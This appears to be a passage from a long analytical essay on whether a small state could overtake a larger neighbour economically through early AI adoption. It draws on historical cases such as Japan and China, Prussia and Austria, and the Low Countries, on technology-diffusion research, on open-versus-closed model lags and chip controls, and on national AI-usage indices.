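Manufacturing figures don't predict Japan's victory either. On Bairoch's figures, Japan had 2.4 per cent of world manufacturing output in both 1880 and 1900, while China's share fell from 12.5 to 6.2 per cent. China still produced more than twice as much as Japan five years after the war. But these figures include hand production, such as clothing, which could not arm a fleet.

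China had access to much the same military technology as Japan. It had been buying foreign weapons since the 1860s, and its northern fleet had two German-built battleships bigger than any Japanese warship. But regional officials controlled China's fleets and many of its best troops, and most of the other fleets stayed out of the war. Japan fought with a national army and navy under one government. The case supports Ding's emphasis on institutions, although his argument is about the economic adoption of technology.

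Colonies and alliances came too late to explain why Japan overtook China. Japan acquired its colonies during and after the war and allied with Britain only in 1902. Neither country had an ally in 1894. Coal is an unlikely explanation, since China had far more of it. Finance is a better one, because the land tax gave Tokyo a dependable national revenue while much of China's tax income stayed in the provinces.

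China's internal crises also explain much of why Japan overtook it. The Taiping civil war of 1850–64 killed tens of millions of people, and Maddison's figures show Chinese output falling by 17 per cent between 1820 and 1870. Japan also started from a better position than people once believed. Broadberry cites research suggesting that Maddison overstated Japan's growth in the late nineteenth century, which implies that the country was richer in 1868 than his figures show. Some of the gains credited to the Meiji reforms therefore came before them.

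Japan passed China in total output only around 1960, and China's long stagnation made this possible. Chinese output rose by about 5 per cent in total between 1820 and 1950. Japan's output then grew by more than 9 per cent a year. In 1973 China's economy was 40 per cent smaller than Japan's, but it would have been more than twice the size of Japan's if it had grown at the world average rate from 1870.

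China's recovery then reversed the ranking. Maddison's purchasing power parity estimates put China ahead again by 2001, with 74 per cent more output than Japan, and at market exchange rates it passed Japan in 2010. Japan's output per person was still nearly six times China's in 2001, but China had ten times as many people. Organski's theory of power transitions predicts such a reversal, though it came more than a century after Japan's reforms.

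### Prussia and Austria, to 1866

In 1866 Prussia had about 19 million people and the Austrian Empire about 35 million. Their war lasted seven weeks, and Prussia won the deciding battle at Königgrätz in Bohemia. Austria then gave up its influence over the German states.

It is unclear whether Prussia had already overtaken Austria economically. Maddison's tables have no row for Prussia, and their row for Austria covers only the territory of today's republic, with 4.5 million people in 1870. The best substitute is Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. The index sets Britain in 1900 at 100, and in 1860 Germany stood at 15 and Austria-Hungary at 11. If Prussia matched the German average, its total industrial output would have been about three quarters of Austria's. Prussia included the Ruhr and Upper Silesian coalfields, so the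 true figure may be higher.

Richard Tilly (2010) argues that eastern Europe industrialised later because it lacked the market-friendly institutions that grew up around rural manufacturing in the north-west. The Austrian Empire extended far into that poorer east. Prussia also led a German customs union that excluded Austria, although several members fought on Austria's side in 1866.

Prussia's military advantages are easier to identify. After Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, Prussia developed short-term conscription with large trained reserves, and a general staff that planned wars in peacetime. In 1866 it moved its troops to the frontier on five railway lines, while Austria had one. Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles that fired several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loaders. However, Austria had better artillery and could have bought breech-loaders.

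Austria had a much larger population than Prussia, but their armies at Königgrätz were about equal in size, partly because Prussia's alliance with Italy forced Austria to keep an army in the south. Austria was also deep in debt after losing a war in 1859, and its government was in dispute with Hungary. Russia had rescued Austria from a Hungarian revolt in 1849 but no longer wanted to help. The battle was close until a second Prussian army arrived in the afternoon, and a delay of several hours might have changed the result.

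Prussia used its victory to turn a temporary advantage in military organisation into a lasting advantage in size. It annexed Hanover and several other states within months and led the unification of Germany five years later. The new German Empire had about 41 million people and Austria-Hungary about 36 million. The main gains that Britain and Japan kept from their victories were overseas, and neither absorbed its larger neighbour.

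### Belgium and the Dutch Republic

Belgium had most of the advantages that might explain Britain's success. It had coal, iron, early access to British machinery, banks that lent to industry, and from the 1830s a state-built railway network. The great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1839, so it had 75 years of peace. It had no large colony until 1885, when its king, Leopold II, took the Congo as his personal possession. The Belgian state annexed the territory in 1908. The decades before 1885 are therefore a fairly clean test of what early industrialisation could do for a small state without an empire.

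Belgium stayed ahead of its neighbours per person for a long time. Bairoch's index of industrialisation per person for 1860 gives Belgium 28, France 20 and Germany 15, and Belgium was still slightly ahead of Germany in 1913. Belgium's total output also rose substantially relative to France's, from 13 per cent of the French level in 1820 to 19 per cent in 1870 and 22 per cent in 1913. But to match France's total output in 1870, Belgium would have needed 7.5 times France's output per person, and it had 1.4 times.

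Belgium's output rose from 17 to 19 per cent of Germany's between 1820 and 1870, but fell to 14 per cent by 1913. Belgium gained at first because it industrialised earlier, and then lost more than that gain once Germany industrialised too.

The Dutch Republic came closer to matching its larger neighbours than Belgium did. In 1700 it had fewer than two million people, but its output was 38 per cent of Britain's and 21 per cent of France's. It had fought three naval wars with England in the previous half-century, and in 1667 its fleet burned English warships at anchor in the Medway.

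Broadberry estimates that the Dutch Republic was the richest country in Europe per person from about the 1540s to the 1800s. For most of that time his figures cover only Holland, its richest province, so they overstate the income of the country as a whole. The end of the lead is also hard to date. Maddison puts the Dutch 8 per cent ahead of Britain per person in 1820, while Leandro Prados puts Britain about 20 per cent ahead. Maddison dismissed Prados's estimates as too unreliable to challenge his own.

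The Dutch decline relative to Britain is clear in total output. Dutch output grew by 6 per cent between 1700 and 1820, while Britain's more than tripled. By 1820 the Dutch economy was only 12 per cent the size of Britain's.

Historians offer several explanations for the Dutch Republic's decline. It borrowed heavily for its wars with Louis XIV and imposed high taxes to pay the interest. Britain and France used tariffs and shipping laws to take trade away from it. It burned peat and had little coal. Its investors lent to the British government. France occupied the country from 1795 to 1813.

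Brezis and colleagues' explanation is that the Dutch stuck with what they did well while England took up cotton. This fits the late eighteenth century better than the decades before it, when Dutch output had already stopped growing. Debt, foreign trade barriers and Britain's faster-growing population contributed in both periods. A smaller state that relies on trade needs its larger neighbours to keep buying, and they can stop even if technology doesn't change.

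### The cases that nobody remembers

Britain, Japan and Prussia are a poor sample for judging how often smaller states overtake larger ones, since people study them because they succeeded. Estimating the chances of a small state with an early start requires counting all such states, including those that stayed small and attracted little attention.

Maddison's tables allow a rough count for western Europe. They list 14 countries separately, and 18 pairs of these share a land border today. In eight pairs, the country with the smaller economy in 1820 had the higher output per person:

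- Belgium beside France, and beside Germany
- the Netherlands beside Germany, and beside Belgium
- Austria beside Germany, and beside Italy
- Denmark beside Germany
- Switzerland beside Germany

None of these smaller economies had passed its neighbour in total output by 1913. By 2001 only the Netherlands had done so, overtaking Belgium, and by then it also had the larger population.

The count is crude. Output per person is an imperfect sign of early adoption, and the Swiss and German figures for 1820 are too close to rank. Germany also appears in five of the eight pairs, so its rapid growth strongly affects the result. But the count does show how unusual the British case was. Britain began with more than half of France's output, whereas in seven of these eight pairs the smaller economy had less than a fifth of the larger one's output.

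Two pairs changed places between 1820 and 1913, when Germany passed France and Finland passed Norway. Both had been poorer per person than the country they overtook, and both had more people than it by 1913. In this sample, a growing population was more likely than a lead in output per person to put a country first in its pair.

The tables have no separate rows for states that a neighbour absorbed, so they leave out another kind of failure. Saxony was one of the first German states to industrialise, but that did not protect it from Prussia, its larger neighbour. It fought beside Austria in 1866 and then had to join a federation under Prussian control.

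Memorable challenges can also mislead when the challenger lost. Daniels and Chang point out that in 1938 Japan had about half of America's population and a tenth of its output, yet built a navy that challenged the Americans in wartime. Japan was a serious opponent for several years, but by 1945 the United States had destroyed most of that navy.

A fair sample would also include larger states that recovered in time. Historians write about Qing China's failed reforms because China lost. A large country that noticed a small neighbour's progress and caught up ten years later would barely appear in histories of overtaking.

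### If the transition takes years

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, asks whether AI will divide countries as the Industrial Revolution did, when industrialising economies pulled away from the rest. The council notes that new technologies raise output only after a lag, and that much of the productivity gain of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. It mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis, because machines that could do all human work would lead to a very different world.

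Daniels and Chang also expected the change to take decades, and observed that industrialisation was revolutionary because of its size, not its speed. If they are right, the historical cases apply fairly directly and are discouraging for most small states. Even Britain, which started with more than half its rival's output, needed over a century to overtake it.

The head-start formula shows how much sooner a smaller state could catch up in a faster transition. Between 1700 and 1820 Britain grew about half a percentage point a year faster than France, so it took a long time to draw level. If Britain had grown at 30 per cent a year and France at 2 per cent, the same gap would have closed in two and a half years. At those rates, Japan would have needed a little over eight years to close the gap it had with China in 1870. But no country in Maddison's tables sustained growth near 30 per cent a year.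 The fastest growth over any of his periods was Japan's 9.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973.

Some of the changes that let smaller states overtake larger ones in the past cannot happen in two or three years. Britain gained on France mainly by adding people, and no country can raise another generation that fast. AI and robots would have to take the place of those extra people, as Shulman expects them to. Prussia's military reforms took decades to pay off, and Japan had been reforming for 26 years when it went to war. A small state that had not built its institutions before a short transition began would probably be too late.

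A faster transition could also help small states by shortening the period of trouble in a larger neighbour that they need in order to overtake it. Britain gained on France partly because of revolution and war, and Japan could not have passed China in total output without more than a century of Chinese stagnation. The Taiping war lasted 14 years and the French Revolution about ten. In either span, a state growing at 30 per cent a year could pass a neighbour five times its size that kept growing at 2 per cent. A long dispute over AI regulation might set the larger state back almost as much as a civil war once did.

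However, the formula overstates the leader's advantage because it assumes the leader keeps its gain once the larger neighbour starts. In these cases the latecomer usually grew faster. Germany grew at 2.8 per cent a year between 1870 and 1913, against 2.0 per cent for Belgium and 1.9 per cent for Britain. China grew at 6.7 per cent a year between 1973 and 2001, against 2.7 per cent for Japan. Latecomers could adopt methods that others had already developed, so a head start gained in a few years might disappear just as quickly.

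## Whether know-how spreads before a lead can grow

Germany, China and other latecomers grew quickly partly because they could copy methods that others had already developed. If a larger neighbour can do the same with AI, a smaller state's head start ends once the neighbour has finished copying.

The length of the lag matters a great deal when growth is fast. Suppose that the smaller state's output doubles every year, while the neighbour's stays flat until it has copied the technology. A lag of *L* years multiplies the smaller state's output by 2^*L*:

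- after four months, 2^(1/3) = 1.26
- after four years, 2^4 = 16

A neighbour that began with five times the smaller state's output would still have four times as much after four months, but less than a third as much after four years. To catch up with that neighbour during a four-month lag, the smaller state would have to double its output about every seven and a half weeks.

### Why followers can copy

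In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson considers several objections to the idea that a leader could do this, and he is most persuaded by the objection that other countries could copy it. Followers can start from the leader's results without having to pay for all the research, including the research that failed.

Much AI know-how has spread through ordinary business. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons before it answers, it showed a graph of performance rising with the computing used per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied American training methods for its R1 model and improved on them. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also collect its answers and train their own models on them. Foreign buyers can learn from physical products too, by taking apart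 a chip or a robot.

A government could forbid such sales, but it would give up income today for a larger share of world output later. Its companies would object, since AI is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. If foreign factories build the new robots, those robots will build the next generation there too. Davidson concludes that a leader could prevent copying only through a large, well-coordinated effort.

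A small state's companies would have even more reason to sell abroad than American or Chinese ones, because nearly all the factories their AI could run are in other countries. Davidson pointed out, in reply to Kokotajlo's Israeli example, that an Israeli AI company would trade mostly with foreign firms unless it worked closely with its government. That may be easier to arrange in a small state, which might have only one or two companies to control. Kokotajlo thought the leading state could then sell other products while keeping its best AI and new industrial machinery at home.

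### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo's main reply was that copied technology would be obsolete by the time it arrived. If human engineers needed two years to take apart a new robot and learn to make it, their copy today would be two years out of date. But if research in the leading country ran a hundred times faster, the leader would make 200 years' worth of progress, at today's rate, in those two years.

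He also expected fewer leaks, because a foreign government can't place a spy among researchers that are AIs, and a leader with better AI could better defend its computers against hackers.

Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too. If the follower had equally good AI, the two years in the example would shrink to about a week. He saw no reason AI would help less with copying than with invention, since a copier starts with a working product or published clues. He agreed that spying and hacking would become harder, but thought they had always mattered less than sales and publications.

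Much of this disagreement is about what AI the follower would have. Kokotajlo imagined engineers without comparable AI, while Davidson assumed that most countries could buy access to it. They then discussed a follower whose AI was six months behind the leader's. Using the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo estimated that when the leader's AI research was running a hundred times faster than normal, the follower's systems would not yet match the best human researchers. Davidson conceded that copying might be too slow in that case. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, giving the follower equally good AI. The follower might then catch up if the industrial build-up still had years to run.

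For most pairs of neighbours, the smaller state's head start is safe from copying only if the larger state can't rent or download AI that is nearly as good. If both rent the same American models, the larger state can use them to study whatever the smaller one produces.

### How long past technologies took to arrive

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studies the spread of 25 technologies through 139 countries over two centuries. It estimates how many years each technology took to reach a country after it was invented, and how intensively the country then used it.

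Their method builds on earlier work by Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010). If you plot the number of telephone lines relative to national output over time, the curves for different countries have roughly the same shape. Late arrival moves a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. The curve flattens as a technology ages, so researchers can estimate from its bend when the technology arrived, even where early records are missing.

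The average arrival lag was 42 years. It ranged from 130 years for the spindles used in mechanised spinning to 6 for the internet. Because these lags run from the date of invention, even leading countries have them. The difference between fast and slow countries says more about how long a head start might last:

| Technology and year of invention | Lag in a fast country (years) | Lag in a slow country (years) | Difference (years) |
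|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles, 1779 | 58 | 171 | 113 |
| Telephone, 1876 | 4 | 92 | 88 |
| Cars, 1885 | 6 | 65 | 59 |
| Personal computers, 1973 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Mobile phones, 1973 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Internet, 1983 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A "fast" country here has a shorter lag than about 90 per cent of those measured, and a "slow" one has a longer lag than about 90 per cent. The estimates are rough, and Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of them as implausible or imprecise. But the gap between Western and non-Western countries clearly narrowed over time. On the fitted lines, a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, while one invented in 1983 reached them only three or four years later.

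By contrast, the gap in how intensively countries used the technologies was wider for newer ones. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones, even after allowing for their lower incomes. This relative intensity fell by about 0.5 per cent for each later year of invention. Comin and Mestieri considered whether the gap had instead widened once, around 1860, but a steady decline in relative intensity fitted the data better.

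These two trends help explain why incomes diverged even though technology spread. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in when technologies arrived and how intensively they were used reproduced about three quarters of this increase. Slow arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use mattered most in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why intensity of use diverged.

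A smaller state could therefore keep gaining on a larger neighbour long after its know-how had spread there, if the neighbour used that know-how less. This is most likely when the neighbour is much poorer. There is much less reason to expect a lasting difference in use between two rich countries such as the Netherlands and Germany.

Neighbours may also copy faster than the average country. Comin, Dmitriev and Rossi-Hansberg found in *The Spatial Diffusion of Technology* (2012) that technologies spread more slowly to countries farther from the leading users, though the effect of distance faded with time. This makes it harder for a small state to keep a lead over a large neighbour, because engineers, suppliers and machines can easily cross a shared border. Distance should matter less for AI software than for robots and the factories that make them, because a company in Chile can download software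 as quickly as one in Belgium.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open AI models give a more recent measure of how fast know-how spreads. Epoch AI scored models on an index that combines many tests. It compared the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the record of the best closed models, which developers keep on their own or rented computers. The open models were four months behind on average, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

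The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

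Other evidence suggests that the lag is longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, which analysed both kinds of test, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. The lag is also longer in some fields. According to Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months behind in reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

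*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a comparison from June 2026, gives a shorter lag. The open model GLM-5.2 scored as high as GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same index, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. The lag measured from the latest closed model that an open model has matched can therefore stay short while the best closed model moves well ahead.

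Even an eight-month lag would let a small state overtake only a neighbour of fairly similar size. If its output doubled yearly, as in the earlier example, it would grow about 1.6-fold in that time. To gain even a few months, the state would need access to closed models that its neighbour lacked, since both can download open ones.

These lags, though, are only between AI models. A larger neighbour that downloaded a model capable of running a robot factory would still have to build the factory, so its economy could be years behind even if its models were only months behind.

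### Restricted release and chip controls

The published gap also leaves out models that developers keep to themselves or share with only a few users, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. Restricting a model delays copying because outsiders can't use it in their own research or collect its answers to train a rival model.

ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argues that neither hardware nor software gives the West a reliable long-term lead, partly because researchers can get close to the frontier by reading open publications. That argument weakens as companies keep more of their best work private. If AI systems did most of the research, outsiders might have little to read.

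A small state with access to a restricted model that its neighbour lacks would probably keep that advantage for several months, until an open model caught up or the developer widened access.

Export controls target hardware instead. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its November 2026 rules on remote access extend the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent. The policy has shifted over time. In 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and then agreed to allow them again.

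Chip controls do little to stop know-how from spreading, since a country without advanced chips can still download a model and read how others trained theirs. But it can't run as many copies. In Comin and Mestieri's terms, controls reduce how intensively a country uses AI more than they delay AI's arrival there.

A complex industry can take much longer to copy than software, and chips are also an example of this. Chinese developers produce open models that trail the best closed ones by months, while the chips Huawei makes still provide only a small fraction of the computing capacity of Nvidia's. Export controls on chipmaking machines are part of the reason, but the industry would be difficult to copy even without them.

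Davidson suggests that the United States and its allies could extend today's chip controls to AGI itself, and that this might be enough for them to outgrow authoritarian countries. Apart from the Netherlands and a few others, small states would have to persuade a larger power to impose such controls on a neighbour for them. A neighbour in the same alliance would probably be exempt.

### When know-how is not enough

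The 2026 essay *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, from the blog ChatGDP, examines what happens when followers know how to automate but find it less profitable. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000.

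In the essay's model, machines become steadily cheaper, so the poorer country automates each task a fixed number of years after the richer one:

*D* = *h* × log₂ *c*

Here *D* is the lag in years, *h* is the time machine costs take to halve, and *c* is how many times higher the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country than in the richer one. If machine costs halve every three years and *c* is 10, the lag is about ten years.

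In the main scenario in ChatGDP, poorer countries are ten years behind the leading economies on the 15-year path to full automation and 18 per cent growth. After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag, because they miss ten years of the full boost to growth. If growth was 2 per cent before, that boost is 16 percentage points, which compounds continuously over ten years to a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or about 5.

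The same arithmetic applies to the invented pair from the discussion of national power, in which the smaller state produces 80,000 dollars per person and its larger neighbour 20,000. If wages differ in the same proportion and machines cost the same in both countries, *c* is 4 and the neighbour's lag is six years. The smaller state then gains by a factor of e^(0.16 × 6), or about 2.6, relative to its neighbour. The neighbour began with 1.5 times the smaller state's total output, so the smaller state overtakes it and is still ahead when both have fully automated. If output per person had been equal in the two countries, wages would have given the smaller state no head start.

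In Brezis and colleagues' model, low wages help a lagging country because the new technology needs many workers. In a rapid AI transition, where machines replace workers, low wages hurt it instead.

The ten-year lag is a guess based partly on Comin and Mestieri's figures for computers, phones and the internet, and partly on smartphones, which took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. The essay's author, who makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, made the lag longer than for computers and the internet because automating production needs expensive machines as well as software.

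Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected that many countries never completed earlier transitions. The spread of electricity and effective use of computers is still incomplete in much of the world two generations on. The essay's author agreed that it was probably too optimistic to assume every follower eventually automates as fully as the leader. If Andersen is right, a rich small state could gain more on a poor neighbour than the model implies.

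AI might instead shorten the lag by supplying expertise that poorer countries lack. For example, a Nigerian chemical plant that couldn't find enough engineers might get the same advice from an AI system. The author hopes this will happen, but doubts that it would outweigh low wages, expensive credit and unreliable electricity. He thinks poorer countries would catch up quickly after the transition only if growth came from ideas they could copy for free, rather than from machines they had to buy.

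A lead can also grow while know-how is spreading. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc after AGI. Better AI encourages the leader to use it more widely, and wider use provides data and experience that improve its AI further. Copying works against this loop. In the simplest case, with plenty of chips and fast investment, the lead grows if

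*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *b*

On the left, *β* is how strongly a lead in using AI speeds up the leader's technical progress, and *ρ* is how strongly a technical lead speeds up the leader's use of AI. On the right, *a* and *b* are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use, respectively, would otherwise close.

Suppose each gap would halve in about five years if left alone, so *a* = *b* = 0.14 and their product is about 0.02. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows, even though the follower copies just as fast as before.

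Nobody knows the values of *β* and *ρ* for an economy with AGI. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions and found that early leads faded in some and grew into extreme dominance in others. He also found that a follower could do much more to prevent that dominance while the gap was still small.

Sytsma says his model can also represent individual countries, but it measures AI use per person. If learning depends on total use, the larger neighbour has an advantage, as it does with manufacturing experience. A small state's companies could make up the difference by selling to foreign customers, but Davidson expects most know-how to spread through such sales.

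## Whether smaller states are adopting AI faster

Small, rich states lead the best-known ranking of AI use. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (The National, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, 73.3 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Singapore came second with 64.3 per cent, and the United States came 21st with 33 per cent. In Sytsma's model, such a lead can reinforce itself. But the ranking comes from Microsoft, which sells AI, and it defines use very loosely.

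### What the measures count

In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), adoption means the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share by scaling up anonymised usage records from its own platforms, rather than by survey, and adjusts for internet access and for its share of each country's devices. It excludes people with very little recorded activity, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that this threshold isn't based on time spent using AI. Someone who tried a chatbot once can therefore count the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

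Microsoft's coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and it gives some countries a regional average because it has too little data for them. In its table for the first quarter of 2026, twelve West African countries all have 10.1 per cent, so Benin can't be compared with Nigeria. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish report on the second quarter, adds that Microsoft does not yet count some newer AI services, and that its next edition will probably raise China's figure.

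Estimates of total AI use also vary widely. Microsoft puts it at 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people. Stanford's AI Index puts the reach of generative AI at about 53 per cent of the world's population, according to Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026). Either the two estimates measure different things or at least one is wrong.

Microsoft has an interest in the result because it sells software to the government of the Emirates, the country it ranks first for AI adoption. Abu Dhabi has given 35,000 government employees access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In a press release about its first-quarter report, Microsoft presented the Emirates' progress alongside a projection that it and its partners would contribute 74.4 billion dollars to the country's economy. These ties don't show that the figures are wrong.

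Anthropic's index measures how much people use its Claude models, rather than how many people use them. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* gives the formula:

usage index = country's share of all Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its population. In the June 2026 edition, which covers 121 countries, Australia came first with 6.40, followed by Singapore, Switzerland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations every day, rather than from a single week as in earlier editions. The index covers only Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in Russia or Iran, and a few heavy users can raise a small country's score.

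Anthropic also gains from the result. The Straits Times article *Anthropic to open Singapore office in October* reported Singapore's score of 5.81 and noted that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is one of Anthropic's major backers.

In late 2025 the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms about their use of AI. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, reports that 27 per cent were not yet using AI, 33 per cent used it infrequently, 31 per cent moderately and only 7 per cent significantly. The central bank has no commercial interest in the results, and asking how much firms use AI is more useful than counting people who have tried a chatbot. Larger firms used AI more, which could hold back a small economy made up mostly of small firms.

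The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index combines existing statistics on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, so it measures a country's readiness for AI rather than its use of AI. When the Fund launched the index in 2024, Singapore, Denmark and the United States had the highest scores. High scores have not guaranteed wide use, at least by Microsoft's measure. Two years later, the United States was only 21st in Microsoft's ranking and Denmark was 22nd.

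### Present-day neighbours

The table compares neighbours on Microsoft's measure. The second-quarter 2026 figures for South-East Asia come from VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á*, the figure for Saudi Arabia from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, and those for Austria, Denmark and Germany from Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. The first-quarter figures come from Microsoft's own table.

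| Smaller and larger neighbour | Use in smaller (%) | Use in larger (%) | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Malaysia | 64.3 | 22.6 | Second |
| Singapore and Indonesia | 64.3 | 14.8 | Second |
| Emirates and Saudi Arabia | 73.3 | 31.4 | Second |
| Emirates and Iran | 70.1 | 12.6 | First |
| Estonia and Russia | No figure | 9.5 | First |
| Finland and Russia | 29.5 | 9.5 | First |
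| Lithuania and Russia | 24.3 | 9.5 | First |
| Netherlands and Germany | 42.1 | 31.1 | First |
| Austria and Germany | 35.4 | 32.3 | Second |
| Denmark and Germany | 32.4 | 32.3 | Second |
| Belgium and France | 39.0 | 47.8 | First |
| Portugal and Spain | 26.4 | 44.2 | First |

Microsoft's table doesn't include Estonia. Finland and Lithuania are rough substitutes, and both are far ahead of Russia, though the Russian figure is one of the least reliable.

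The widest gaps in AI adoption are between rich states and poorer neighbours. The gaps between countries of similar wealth are narrower, with the smaller country ahead in some cases and the larger in others. Denmark and Germany are level, and Belgium and Portugal trail their larger neighbours.

The Emirati figure may be too high. Most of the country's residents are migrant workers, many of them in construction and domestic service, and office workers probably account for more of the activity on Microsoft's platforms. Microsoft adjusts for device ownership and internet access, but these adjustments may not fully correct for this difference. Even if the true figure were 50 per cent, the Emirates would be well ahead of Saudi Arabia.

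A smaller state can also have a higher adoption rate than a larger neighbour but fewer users in total. Singapore has about 4.4 million people of working age, so its adoption rate implies fewer than 3 million users. Indonesia's much lower rate implies nearly 30 million. If AI companies learn from the total amount of use, they have about ten times as many people to learn from in Indonesia.

Smaller states don't always lead their larger neighbours on Anthropic's index either. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, ahead of Indonesia at 0.36. In June 2026, Uruguay scored 1.89, ahead of Argentina (1.48) and Brazil (0.96), but Paraguay, which borders the same two countries, scored 0.59.

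### Whether small size predicts use

Nobody seems to have published a study testing whether population size predicts AI use after controlling for income, education and language. Such a study would have to exclude countries whose figures are regional averages, because identical figures for Togo and Nigeria would make size look irrelevant even if it mattered.

Anthropic suggested that higher income might largely account for the lead of small, advanced countries such as Israel and Singapore in using Claude. It found that a country with 1 per cent higher output per person had about 0.7 per cent higher use. If one country is *m* times as rich per person as another, its expected use is *m*^0.7 times as high.

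Uruguay's output per person is roughly 2.3 times Brazil's at market exchange rates, so income alone predicts 2.3^0.7, or about 1.8, times as much use of Claude. The actual ratio is 2.0. Uruguay's higher income could therefore explain nearly all of its lead over Brazil.

Singapore scores higher than its income predicts. It is about 18 times as rich per person as Indonesia, so its score would be expected to be 7.6 times Indonesia's, but in 2025 it was nearly 13 times as high. Stanford's AI Index also found a strong overall link between income and use, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore above the level their incomes predicted.

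Western Europe offers a rough test of size among countries that are all fairly rich. In the 18 pairs of neighbours from the earlier count of economies since 1820, the country with fewer people has the higher rate of AI use in 11, on Microsoft's first-quarter figures. This modest apparent advantage for smaller countries depends on Germany, the most populous country in the group, which trails all six of its neighbours. Without Germany, the smaller country leads in only five of the remaining 12 pairs, while the country with higher output per person leads in ten. The two exceptions are France's leads over Belgium and Switzerland, which are both smaller and richer than France.

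So the western European figures reflect slow adoption in Germany and fast adoption in France more than they reflect country size. Twelve pairs are too few to settle the question, and they overlap, with France appearing in four.

Small states are also common at the bottom of the world table. Armenia, with about 3 million people, has an adoption rate of 7.4 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent in neighbouring Turkey. Laos has 7.8 per cent and neighbouring Vietnam 26.5 per cent. Looking only at leaders such as Singapore and the Emirates would miss these countries.

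National averages also favour city-states. Singapore is a single city, while Indonesia's figure combines Jakarta with thousands of islands, some with poor internet connections. Large countries also have places where adoption is high. In Anthropic's 2025 data, people in Washington, DC, used Claude 3.82 times as much as their share of the American population would suggest. Anthropic (2026) later found that use was becoming more even across American states and, if the trend lasted, would be equal per person within two to five years, but differences between countries persisted. A larger neighbour with one advanced region may therefore be able to catch up faster than its average suggests.

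The effect of language is harder to separate from other factors. Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in AI use in Japan and South Korea to models' improved Japanese and Korean. South Korea's rate of use rose from 25.9 to 40.6 per cent in about a year. On a standard test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Japanese. GPT-4o narrowed the gap to 9 points, and on a harder version of the test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

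A small state with its own language might wait longer for good AI, since developers have less text to train on and fewer potential customers. Singapore and Ireland avoid this problem because people there work in English. Yet Norway, whose language has only about 5 million speakers, has an adoption rate of 49.4 per cent, and Austria is ahead of Germany although both use German. Language may delay adoption in some countries, but it doesn't explain these differences.

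Education may matter too. According to Microsoft, about 70 per cent of people in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, have basic digital skills, compared with 48 per cent in the Global South. Wealth, schooling and internet access rise together, so a comparison of national averages can't show how much each contributes to AI adoption.

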